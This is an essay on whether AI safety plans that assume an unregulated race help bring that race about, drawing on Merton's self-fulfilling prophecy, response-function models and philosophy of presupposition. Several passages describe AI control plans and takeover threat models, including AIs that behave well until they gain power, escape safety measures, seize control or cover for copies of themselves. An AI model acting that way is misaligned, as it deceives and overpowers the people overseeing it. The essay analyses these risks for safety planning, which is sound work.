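# Self-fulfilling assumptions in AI safety plans written for a reckless race

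## Safety plans that take a race for granted

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including humans losing control of them altogether. Part of its literature sets out plans for what AI companies, governments and researchers should do as AI systems become more capable. Some of these plans describe what a careful world would do, and others describe what could still go right in a careless one.

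Under race conditions, developers compete and none slows down, governments regulate very little, and timelines are short. In this field, short timelines mean that AI able to replace the top human AI researchers is only a few years away. A plan for race conditions usually takes the form "if conditions are C, do X", as any contingency plan does. Nobody reads a hospital's flood plan as a forecast of a flood, let alone an argument for one.

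Critics think the comparison with the flood fails because writing a flood plan has no effect on the river, while an AI safety plan may reach the company leaders, officials and researchers whose choices decide whether there is a race. If the people who worry most about AI write as though nobody will ever slow down, those readers may come to treat the race as settled and act accordingly. The assumption would then be self-fulfilling, meaning that it becomes true, or closer to true, because people act on it. The planners answer that race conditions are likely whatever they write, and that someone should think about them in advance.

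### What three of the plans assume

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) begins with an imaginary request. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The leaders of an AI company tell him that they fully expect to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027. They will carry out whatever plan he gives them, as long as it delays them by no more than three months. Hobbhahn wants to have the best possible answer ready. He could find so few detailed plans in public that he published his own attempt, mainly to prompt better ones.

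In his scenario, an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027 with no loss in capability. In 2028 the companies have between ten thousand and a million automated researchers. By 2030 billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities work in every part of society, including politics and the military. These dates are his median estimates, but he argues that anyone who gives the scenario more than a 10% chance should agree that there ought to be a plan for it.

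Hobbhahn bases these dates on the speed of progress since GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), the lack of any fundamental obstacle that he can see in the current way of building these systems, and the AI companies' own public forecasts. He knows that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate, but he gives their forecasts a lot of weight anyway, partly because some people who have left the companies still argue for short timelines. The companies whose forecasts he relies on are also the audience for his plan, and this small circularity matters for the critics' case.

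Hobbhahn assumes for the purposes of the post that "nobody is willing to stop racing". He also assumes that some voluntary commitments and outside audits may become compulsory, but that there will be no major international treaties or bigger legislation in the United States or Britain. In his default scenario, the leading project is almost certainly American, and the US government and military protect it from theft and attack without slowing the race.

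Hobbhahn calls these assumptions conservative, meaning that the plan relies on as little help as possible. He wants as many favourable conditions as possible, including trustworthy company leaders, no war and decent international governance, but sets them aside to find the bare minimum. He compares the result to asking for brakes on a car before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags. He also acknowledges that a company that refuses to wait more than three months might refuse to pay for much of the rest of the plan.

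The company in that story is in a hurry but willing to listen. Later the same month, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote about a company that mostly isn't willing to listen. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) sorts AI developers by how much caution they can manage. The first type is careful enough that the total risk from AI would be minimal if every developer behaved the same way. It wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AIs are trying hard to get around the safety measures. The second is a reasonable developer in a great rush. The third is also in a great rush, but it is unreasonable, bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The last is a developer in a war for survival that no longer cares whether the enemy or the AIs win.

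Shlegeris expects competition to keep developers from meeting the top standard. He works through the case of an unreasonable developer in a rush. Ten people inside the company are seriously concerned that its AI systems may turn against human interests, while everyone else pays lip service to the idea. The ten have little political capital and perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them, and the company will drop any of their measures that gets in a colleague's way. Shlegeris thinks this could happen if a single careless company is in the lead, or if many companies are deploying powerful AI at once. In the second case, he thinks it very likely that at least some of them will be this careless.

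He says little about regulation. In the scenario, nobody outside the company makes it behave better, and the only outsiders who appear are researchers whose work the ten can import.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, put cases like these on a single scale. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by political will, meaning how much cost companies and governments will accept in order to reduce the risk from AI. Political will buys lead time, the months or years that a developer can spend on safety before a competitor catches up. Lead time in turn lowers takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended) seize control from humans. Despite the title there are five plans. A machine-written abstract of the post, in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography, gives these figures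 for them:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | No separate figure in the abstract |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | No separate figure in the abstract |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | None given | No separate figure in the abstract |
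| E | Almost nobody | None given | 75% |

The lower part of this table describes race conditions. Under Plan A, governments have stopped the race, and under Plan B, one government is buying time. Under Plan C, the leading company gives up a few months while its rivals keep going. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario of ten employees. Under Plan E, there is so little safety work that the main job is to create some political will.

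Critics focus on the advice that comes with the scale. According to the abstract, people should aim their efforts mainly at Plans C and D, and the people who matter most are the staff and leaders of AI companies. A reader could fairly conclude that the plan with a 7% risk is appealing but unrealistic, and that serious people work on plans further down the scale.

The planners don't claim that the lower plans are safe. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, returned to Plan C in a 2026 technical roadmap. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a summary of that document, puts the leader's advantage at 1 to 12 months, a wider range than in 2025. It describes a leading company responsible enough to slow down for several months but still inclined to press on at a large risk to win. Even so, takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely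 outcome" of the plan. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

All three plans come from a small circle of colleagues. Hobbhahn thanks Greenblatt and Shlegeris for comments on his post, and Shlegeris says that many of his ideas took shape in conversation with Greenblatt. Their agreement that the race will go on is therefore better described as a shared working assumption than as a conclusion three experts reached independently.

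### Why anyone plans for this

The planners focus on race conditions because they think these are likely and that too few people have prepared for them. Shlegeris thinks it "pretty likely" that, if timelines are short, at least some of the competing companies will have no more political will than in his scenario. He also worries that a lot of safety planning imagines a responsible developer with a comfortable lead. He asks for somewhat more attention to the pessimistic cases, but doesn't suggest that everybody should drop the others.

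If race conditions hold with probability *p*, and more planning would cut takeover risk by *d* in that case, then the expected benefit of the planning is *p* × *d*. The claim that race conditions are likely is a claim that *p* is large. Neglect of this planning is a reason to expect a large *d*, since the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easiest improvements. Hobbhahn's 10% threshold follows the same reasoning, because a modest *p* is enough to justify some preparation when the loss would be enormous.

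In July 2026 Greenblatt, Larsen and four others published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a consultant's summary, reports odds from one of the scenario's supplements. Five of the authors gave a 25% to 50% chance of a race at close to full speed, the most likely path, and a 3% to 15% chance of the slowdown they recommend. These odds don't belong in the table above because *AI 2040* defines the letters A to D somewhat differently. If the odds are roughly right, a field that prepared only for the slowdown would probably be preparing for something that won't happen.

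High odds alone don't justify planning for a scenario, because *d* could be tiny. One commenter on Shlegeris's post observed that plans differ hugely in how useful they are, so the best plan may be one that helps only in a minority of futures. Others doubted that the ten employees could do much. One thought that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, and guessed that the team would get about 0.3% of the company's computing power, a tenth of what Shlegeris had imagined. On that view, the scenario is realistic except that it overstates what the ten can achieve. Another commenter, who had argued for years that AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2028, replied that people keep neglecting the near-term case because it is hard to plan for, and called this a bad pattern.

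Everyone in that exchange treats *p* as a fact about the world that planners can estimate and then plan around. The objection that such plans are self-fulfilling is that *p* depends partly on the planners themselves.

### The charge, step by step

The charge that safety plans written for a race help bring it about is usually made only in part, sometimes by people on the planners' own side. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay in favour of methods that need few extra resources to make AI systems do what people intend, concedes that good plans might give people an excuse to call for "full speed ahead". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answers the objection that America would never agree to slow down with "Not with that attitude." *AI 2040* applies the idea to its own recommendations. It accepts that choosing the lesser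 evil is generally right, but declines to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. It prefers to promote something actually good, on the grounds that it can happen if enough people do the same. This reasoning deliberately relies on a self-fulfilling assumption, which raises the question of whether resignation to a race could also be self-fulfilling.

A reconstruction of the full argument from these pieces has five premises:

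1. The plans assume race conditions.
2. People with influence over whether race conditions last read the plans, or pick up the assumptions from others who have read them.
3. Reading the plans makes these people expect race conditions more strongly.
4. People who expect race conditions more strongly act in ways that make those conditions more likely to last.
5. The harm from this is greater than the good that the plans do.

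If all five premises are true, publishing such plans in their present form makes the world more dangerous. The damage in premise 4 is called entrenchment, which means a lasting rise in the chance that race conditions continue. If a plan only makes a reader gloomy for a week before they go back to lobbying for regulation, it has not caused entrenchment.

The plans mostly do assume race conditions, but unevenly. Hobbhahn openly assumes all three. Shlegeris describes one kind of company and leaves the rest of the world vague. Greenblatt's scale includes two plans in which a government deliberately secures extra time. The planners also try to change the conditions they assume. Shlegeris's list of jobs for the ten employees starts with gathering concrete evidence of danger to raise political will, and Plan E is entirely about raising political will. A critic has to explain why those parts of the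 plans don't outweigh the rest.

Hobbhahn addresses his plan to AI companies and wants them to publish their own. The commenters on Shlegeris's post include at least one person who had resigned from OpenAI and another who drew on experience at Google. So people close to the companies read this material, but this doesn't show that it reaches chief executives or ministers, who have far more say over whether the race continues.

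Whether reading such plans changes expectations is harder to judge. A plan of the form "if C, do X" gives no information about how likely C is, but Hobbhahn and Shlegeris also tell readers that their conditions are plausible or likely. Presentation matters too, and Shlegeris now regrets how he presented a plan of this kind in a 2023 talk. But a chief executive who already intends to race, and who assumes that every rival does too, won't expect a race any more strongly after reading a blog post. If the charge of self-fulfilment is right, the effect has to come mainly through people who are still undecided, such as officials, new researchers and company staff wondering how hard to push.

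Assuming a race could make one more or less likely, depending on how people respond. Someone who reads that the default path carries a 75% risk of takeover may give up on regulation, or may be frightened into demanding it. In the second case the assumption becomes self-defeating, because people's response to it makes it less true.

Comments under Shlegeris's post hint at how a plan might steer people. The first question was whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should quit the leading companies in protest. Someone who advises people thinking of leaving replied that they usually recommend staying if the company has very few safety staff. That may be excellent advice, but it also means fewer public resignations, which are one way outsiders learn that a company is being careless.

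In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Akash pointed out that plans that assume governments won't react in time leave out much of the work that could make them react. He had in mind demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior policymakers, and proposals prepared for when a government becomes worried. He said that he wasn't really criticising the post, and he thought the assumption reasonable but far from certain. One example he gave was how suddenly the US government changed its approach to national security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The assumption could help fulfil itself without changing the mind of anyone powerful, because a small field has limited hours and spends them on what its plans list.

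Greenblatt's two figures give a rough scale for weighing the harm against the good. Takeover risk is 68 percentage points higher under Plan E than under Plan A, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan A to Plan E would add about 0.7 points of overall risk. A single blog post is unlikely to cause a shift that large, and a shift between neighbouring plans would add less risk. But with gaps this wide, a critic doesn't need to show that the plans have a large effect on the race, because even a small effect could cancel out the benefit of a plan that helps only a little.

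Defenders of the plans can use the same arithmetic. If race conditions will hold regardless, the plans do almost nothing to entrench them, and even a slight improvement in how a careless company behaves is worth having. Someone could also accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, believing that the plans contribute a little to the race but that publishing them was still right.

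## How an assumption can make itself true

Sociologists and economists were studying how beliefs make themselves true decades before anyone wrote a plan for an AI race. They usually start from the Thomas theorem, which W. I. Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas published in 1928: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have effects even if the belief is mistaken.

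Most mistaken beliefs don't become any truer when people act on them. If a shopper wrongly thinks a shop has closed and stays at home, the shop stays open. The critics' charge against safety plans depends on the special case in which acting on a belief makes it true.

### Merton's bank

Robert Merton named this special case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is healthy. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that it can't pay its debts, and depositors queue for their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so each withdrawal weakens the bank, and a longer queue makes the rumour easier to believe. By the end of Thursday the withdrawals have left the bank unable to pay its debts, which makes the rumour true.

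Merton described a self-fulfilling prophecy as beginning with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", which then makes the false belief come true. Whoever spread the belief can cite the outcome as evidence that they were right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

He also gave an example much closer to an AI race. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both build up weapons and armies, and the expectation of war helps cause a war.

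Merton's bank was fictional, and real banks of the period fit the story less well than its fame suggests. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) reviews the statistical studies and finds that runs could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a while, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed had already differed from the survivors in their underlying finances. Solvent banks could survive a run because their large depositors knew more about the bank's position and did not panic.

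The planners make the same kind of argument when they answer that race conditions are likely no matter what they write. If they are right, what looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy is an accurate reading of the situation. Biggs suggests telling the two apart by changing the belief, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Nobody can run this test on the AI industry.

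Merton concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies operate only where no deliberate institutional control stops them. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, rising to 2,276 in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Those laws did more than calm people down, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of panic alone. But an insured depositor has no reason to withdraw money because of a rumour. A plan that assumes minimal regulation also assumes the absence of the most obvious institutional control.

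### Assumptions that are already partly true

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at the outset. But when Hobbhahn published his short-timeline plan in January 2025, AI companies were already competing hard and governments were doing little to slow them. Anyone who applies Merton's definition strictly can immediately dismiss the charge that such plans are self-fulfilling, because the planners were describing real conditions.

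But the wording causes problems even in ordinary cases. Biggs considers police who attack an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was violent beforehand, yet it could still be true that the crowd would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs therefore requires only that the original belief be "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if it could have been different and would then have created a different reality.

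Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, goes further and replaces true and false with probabilities. He calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling if spreading it raises the probability of the predicted event. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in a presidential election, and the only ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, which has less than one chance in a thousand. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who hadn't intended to vote turn out for him. Now Jones leads by nine, and Smith needs all ten coins. The broadcast has reversed the odds without making a Jones victory certain, so a definition that requires the prediction to turn a certain falsehood into a certain truth would exclude this case.

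This version fits safety plans much better. If the chance that race conditions last was 70% before people read the plans and 72% afterwards, the assumption was reasonable to begin with and also slightly self-fulfilling, so the planners and their critics could both be right.

Kopec is mainly concerned with how a prediction can change the evidence for the theory behind it. Suppose an analyst theorizes that one particular voter in a three-person election will back candidate X, and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction and the other two voters toss coins, X is three times as likely to win if the theory is true as if it is false. If hearing the prediction makes one of the other voters back X, the ratio drops to two. In other versions of the example, the prediction makes a win stronger evidence for the theory, or even evidence against it. So if a race carries on after years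 of plans for a race, that is some evidence about whether the planners understood the world, but how much depends on how their writing influenced events.

A plan could also speed up the race without anyone believing its assumptions. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scientist who predicts the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles. Editors cover the prediction because the scientist is well known, without caring whether it is right, and their coverage brings the total up to the predicted number. Harel doesn't want to count this as self-fulfilling, because nobody acted on a belief that the prediction inspired. By the same distinction, if a safety technique speeds up the race by making AI models easier to sell, that is a real drawback of the technique, but the plan's assumption hasn't fulfilled itself.

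Biggs adds a condition that critics may not want: at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their own belief is shaping the outcome. British drivers keep to the left because they expect everyone else to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. An executive who says "we have to race because they will" may be closer to the drivers than to Merton's depositors. If so, the race would be no less dangerous, but explaining the loop to everybody might not stop it, much as a depositor who understands bank runs still has good reason to join the queue.

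### The response function

A simple mathematical model can help show how much difference a belief makes and for how long. Let *p* be the probability that people assign to race conditions continuing. They invest, hire, lobby and write laws based on that belief, and their actions make the actual probability *F*(*p*), where *F* is the response function. A forecast is stable if it remains correct when people believe it and act on it, which means that *F*(*p*) = *p*. Such a value of *p* is called a fixed point.

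A fixed point may not exist. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to the forecast and so make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about a commodity market in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both proofs use a theorem from topology and require people's response to the forecast to be continuous and to stay within fixed limits.

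When the belief is a single probability, *F*(0) can't be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the line where belief and reality match. *F*(1) can't be above 1, so the curve ends on or below that line. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere.

If the response does jump, there may be no fixed point. Perdomo (2025) gives a case in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* where any forecast up to 50% makes the event one percentage point likelier than forecast and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely, so no single number is correct. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Palacio-Vera points out that even where a fixed point exists, forecasters can find it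 only if they know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them.

The argument about AI, though, depends less on whether a stable forecast exists than on what happens after someone shifts the belief. As an invented example, suppose that when people believe a continued race has probability *p*, their conduct makes the actual probability *F*(*p*) = 0.35 + 0.5*p*. There is a 35% chance of a continued race even if nobody expects one, and each extra point of belief adds half a point. The only stable forecast is 0.70. Now suppose that a wave of gloomy plans pushes belief up to 0.80. The actual probability becomes 0.75. People notice and lower their belief to 0.75, which reduces the probability to 0.725, and so on back to 0.70. The plans were weakly self-fulfilling for a while, but they had no lasting effect on the probability.

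A different function gives a very different result. Suppose there are three developers, each races with probability *p* independently of the others, and a race continues if at least two take part. Then *F*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. This function has stable fixed points at 0 and 1 and an unstable one at 0.50, so a forecast slightly above or below 0.50 moves further away from it with each revision. The table shows what happens if people revise their belief after every round.

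| Round | 0.35 + 0.5*p*, starting at 0.80 | 3*p*² − 2*p*³, starting at 0.45 | 3*p*² − 2*p*³, starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.706 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.702 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.701 | 0.017 | 0.983 |

After seven rounds, a ten-point difference in starting belief becomes the difference between almost no chance of a race and near certainty. Raising belief from 0.70 to 0.80 would change very little here, because belief was already heading to 1. The effect of a small push depends on the slope of *F* at the fixed point. The push fades if the slope is between −1 and 1, and grows if the slope is more than 1.

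With the curved function, "there will certainly be a race" and "there will certainly be no race" are both correct forecasts if everyone believes them, so a forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy. Perdomo makes a related point with his jumping example. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but could hardly do worse at predicting individual outcomes. Announcing 0% or 100% would have been right 99 times in 100. So a good record doesn't show that the forecaster had no influence on the outcome, or that a different forecast wouldn't have changed it.

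Both patterns occur in practice. Biggs describes an online experiment in which visitors could see how often other people had downloaded each song. Partway through, the experimenters reversed the popularity figures. The worst songs gained downloads and the best ones lost them, but over time the very best songs regained popularity. Teachers' expectations seem to work in a similar way. They affect pupils' results, but the effect appears to shrink over the following years instead of building up.

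Strong feedback can spread a belief without making it permanent. In his 1920 investment fraud in Boston, Charles Ponzi paid early investors their promised returns with later investors' money. This convinced more people to invest, and the sums coming in quadrupled every month. Then a newspaper found out that Ponzi had once been arrested for fraud, and the scheme collapsed within the year.

The linear example is also a little too reassuring, because it assumes a one-time rise in belief. If writers kept everyone's belief ten points above the true probability indefinitely, the true probability would settle at 0.80. A short-lived change of belief can also have lasting effects. Suppose that while people are more pessimistic, a government abandons treaty talks that it can't easily restart, and that this raises the 0.35 in the formula to 0.40. The stable forecast then becomes 0.80, even after everybody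 has forgotten the plans. Critics who worry about entrenchment should probably look for decisions of this kind, which are easier to find than changes in mood.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

In the cases described so far, a stronger belief in the race makes the race more likely. A stronger belief can also make the race less likely, in which case the assumption is self-defeating. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote and set it aside. Harel quotes the standard example, from the philosopher R. C. Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, farmers believe the prediction and plant something else, and so the glut never happens.

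The best-known real case of a warning helping to prevent the harm it predicted is probably the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most uses of them in spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which they later strengthened until it phased out the gases almost completely. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica some decades later. Molina and Rowland were right about the chemistry, but the assumption that industry would go on making the gases turned out to be false, largely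 because people took the warning seriously.

An assumption is self-defeating when the response function *F* slopes downwards. For example, *F*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p* has its stable forecast at 0.60. If a frightening report raises belief to 0.70, the probability drops to 0.55. People relax, and the probability rises to 0.625, then falls again, approaching 0.60. A successful warning can wear off just as a gloomy one can, unless somebody turns the alarm into something durable while it lasts, as governments did for ozone with the Montreal Protocol.

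Palacio-Vera sorts people by how they respond to what they expect others to do. "Trackers" do the same, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, a group with a good share of hermits normally settles at a level that depends on people's incentives, whatever anyone forecast. If nearly everyone is a tracker, any forecast that people fully believe comes true. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker. Whether companies behave this way depends on what each stands to gain or lose. A government that regulates because it expects a reckless race is closer to a hermit, and the same plan could reach both the company and the government.

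One event can fulfil one belief and defeat another. Biggs recounts how economists found that shares in small companies gave better returns than shares in large ones, contrary to the theory that prices already reflect all relevant information. Investors bought small companies to profit from the discovery, and their buying removed the difference, which made the theory look better.

### What entrenchment would take

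How much a plan can entrench the race depends first on how much influence its readers have. Suppose they hold a tenth of the influence over whether the race continues, and the plan raises their belief in a race by ten percentage points. Average belief, weighted by influence, then rises by one point. With the linear function, this adds half a point to the probability of a race, and the effect soon fades. With the curved function, the rise changes the outcome only if average belief was already within a point of the threshold.

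Even a plan with few readers can sometimes do harm. It takes many depositors to break a bank, but Biggs notes that a tiny minority of investors was enough to remove the small-company advantage. Only a few companies and governments can lead an AI race, so a handful of readers may be enough there too, if they have influence in those companies and governments.

For the assumption to make itself true, those readers also have to give up on regulation more often than they are frightened into demanding it. Whether they do depends on the particular people and can't be worked out from the mathematics.

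Finally, the effect has to last, either because belief was near a tipping point or because someone did something hard to undo while belief was raised. This is easier for critics to show if the race is finely balanced, with companies and governments watching one another for signs of restraint. The defenders' reply that the race will go on regardless amounts to saying that *F* is nearly flat.

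## Assuming, predicting and recommending

An author can suppose race conditions for the sake of argument, predict them, accept them or recommend them. Whether a plan makes anyone expect a race depends partly on which of these readers think the author is doing. The four are easy to confuse because the sentence "nobody slows down" can express any of them. A longer example sentence helps to tell them apart, and so does asking what would prove the author wrong.

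| What the author does with the race | Test sentence | What would show a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Supposes it | "If nobody slows down, do X." | X wouldn't help even then |
| Predicts it | "Nobody will slow down." | Somebody slows down |
| Accepts it | "Nobody will slow down, and I'm not going to try to change that." | A reasonable effort would have changed it |
| Recommends it | "Nobody should slow down." | Slowing down would have been better |

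An author who assumes a race only for the sake of argument can add "though I expect governments to step in" without contradiction. An author who predicts a race can't consistently add that, but can still hate the idea, as a doctor can predict a death without recommending it. People who accept a race aren't trying to stop it, either because they find it tolerable or because they think it's terrible but somebody else's responsibility.

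One plan can mix these attitudes. Hobbhahn predicts short timelines but only assumes that nobody will stop racing. Hardly any safety planner recommends a race, but an assumption can be self-fulfilling without a recommendation. Readers would only have to mistake it for a prediction, and then treat the prediction as a reason to stop trying to prevent the race.

### How readers fill the gaps

Ordinary conversation gives people a lot of practice at turning suppositions into beliefs. David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation with a baseball game. A batter who walks to first base after three bad pitches instead of four has made a mistake, and the score doesn't change to make his move correct. In a conversation, what people take for granted often does change to make a remark acceptable. "Even George Lakoff could win" makes sense only if Lakoff isn't a leading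 candidate, so a listener who knows nothing about the election will start to assume that he isn't, although nobody has said so. Lewis called this accommodation, and a listener can stop it by objecting, "What do you mean, even George?"

Suppose a safety plan contains the sentence "Since no regulator will step in, the company should spend its three months on monitoring." The author is arguing for monitoring. A reader may dispute that recommendation and still come away assuming that no regulator will step in. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) has an everyday example. Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob replies that the sister can take a bus. He has rejected Alice's excuse, but they both now take it for granted that she has a sister.

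Bob is right to believe the sister exists, because Alice would know. Readers have less reason to trust an AI researcher about what a legislature will do. They should probably give more weight to a planner's assumptions about monitoring than to the planner's assumptions about Congress, but they can't tell from the grammar of the sentence which assumptions deserve more weight.

Listeners may also already have opinions. *Lewis*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, raises the question of whether listeners who accommodate a speaker by filling a gap in their beliefs would also give up something they already believed. If they wouldn't, accommodation is less likely to sway a senator with firm views on AI regulation than a student reading about the subject for the first time. The handout also lists "You will shut the door" as a way of giving an order. Similarly, a chief executive who tells the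 staff "we won't slow down" is both making a prediction and announcing a decision.

Lewis extended his account to plans. In his example, two people are plotting to steal plutonium, and one tells the other to drive the getaway car up to the side gate. If nobody had mentioned a car before, the plan now includes one. The gate is different because the plotters assume it already exists. In a plan for race conditions, the safety measures are like the car and the race is like the gate. It's natural for engineers to write this way, but companies and governments are still creating the race, and some of the people involved may read the plan.

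Lewis's plotters might be working out the theft only to show that the plant needs better security, assuming throughout that the theft will never happen. Someone who overheard only the part about the getaway car couldn't tell whether they were thieves or inspectors.

A group can talk as though something were true even if no one in it believes it. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the glass holds sparkling water, but he lets it pass because the drink doesn't matter. Alice may know this too, and have said "martini" only because she thought Bob believed it was one. AI safety researchers could be in the same position with regulation. Each might privately think it has a fair chance but write as if it were hopeless, because the others seem to think so. Stalnaker counts contingency planning among the legitimate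 reasons for treating a claim as true without believing it. But a newcomer who hears such talk may mistake it for considered opinion.

Lewis's account also suggests a remedy, which is to mention the options being ignored. In his example, an official caught in a scandal says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim to have been fighting Communism, and asks what else he can do. Lewis replies that he could put the public interest first for once. The official had been ignoring every option that would end his career, but once Lewis mentions one, he can't truthfully say that he has only two options. Lewis noticed that ignored possibilities enter a conversation more easily than they leave it, though he said he didn't know why.

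An executive who says "we have to race" is probably leaving out the options that would lose the company its lead. Someone who replies "you could stop" puts one of them back into the discussion. Akash did much the same for government action in the comments on Hobbhahn's post. Raising an option doesn't make it realistic, and Lewis himself warned against treating a change as an advance towards truth just because it is hard to reverse. But a single objection can undo a good deal of accommodation, as long as the plan's readers also see the objection.

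### "Conservative" assumptions

Engineers use the word "conservative" much as Hobbhahn does in *What's the short timeline plan?*. If tests show that a beam can hold ten tonnes, a cautious engineer may design the bridge as though it could hold five. This deliberate underestimate is safe because a beam that is stronger than assumed only makes the bridge stronger. It doesn't mean the engineer expects the beam to break at six tonnes.

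Hobbhahn's conservative assumptions are mostly technical. He assumes that there will be no breakthrough in interpretability (methods for understanding what happens inside an AI model), that today's safety tools will improve but no fundamentally new ones will appear, and that the basic design of AI systems won't change. The assumption about governance is in the same list, and to a researcher it looks much like the others.

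But a neural network doesn't become harder to interpret because Hobbhahn assumed it would stay hard, although a gloomy post might put somebody off interpretability research. The assumption about governments could fulfil itself much more easily than the technical ones, because it concerns the choices of people who can read it. A minister who learns that safety experts are assuming no legislation in their plans may well conclude that the experts don't expect any, or even that they don't need it.

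Suppose a planner privately gives strong regulation a 30% chance but, to be cautious, writes a plan that assumes zero. If a reader who also thought 30% mistakes the zero for a forecast, they will become far more confident of a race, even though the planner's opinion hasn't changed. The planner could avoid this by publishing both numbers.

Leaving government help out of a plan also isn't always cautious. It does no harm if the help would only add to the plan, but it can be dangerous if the help would change which plan is best. Hobbhahn wants a company in a race to put its first human-level AIs to work on safety research, and imagines them doing a century's worth in less than a year. That may be the best option when nobody will wait, but if a government could enforce a pause, waiting might be much safer than trusting those AIs with the work. A company that followed the plan without checking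 whether it could get a pause would be taking an unnecessary risk.

### The talk that Shlegeris regretted

Authors can slip between assuming, predicting and recommending as easily as their readers can. In a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Shlegeris described what he thought a company would do, and ought to do, if very powerful AI arrived soon.

His imaginary company, Magma, is close to building AI that could transform the world. If it holds back, there is a large risk that somebody else's AI will cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its own AI as fully as it can, that AI may seize power. The race isn't completely cutthroat, so Magma has room to be somewhat less efficient than its rivals and has to decide how best to use that room.

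Shlegeris began with the method he expected a company to use by default, which was to train a model to predict text from the internet and then reward it for answers that people liked. He saw two ways this could end in disaster. The people judging the answers might miss something the AI knew, or the AI might behave well until it had real power, like the flattering daughters in *King Lear*.

Under Shlegeris's improved plan, Magma would use AI systems to help check each other's work. It would stage fake opportunities to seize power, to see whether the model took them. It would train models to report any sign of a coup, including one by copies of themselves, and keep them away from especially dangerous jobs, such as looking after nuclear launch codes. None of these measures was guaranteed to work. Shlegeris compared the plan to summoning unreliable spirits and getting enough work out of them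 before they staged a coup. He found it somewhat reassuring that dictators can stay in power for years in countries full of people who hate them.

Early in the talk, he warned the audience that he would be mixing recommendations with predictions. He thought much of what companies should do would be obvious when the time came, so they would mostly do it. Someone had already complained that his title made the proposal sound more like a consensus than it was. He also said that his job was to make one period of a year or two go well, and that problems outside that period were for somebody else.

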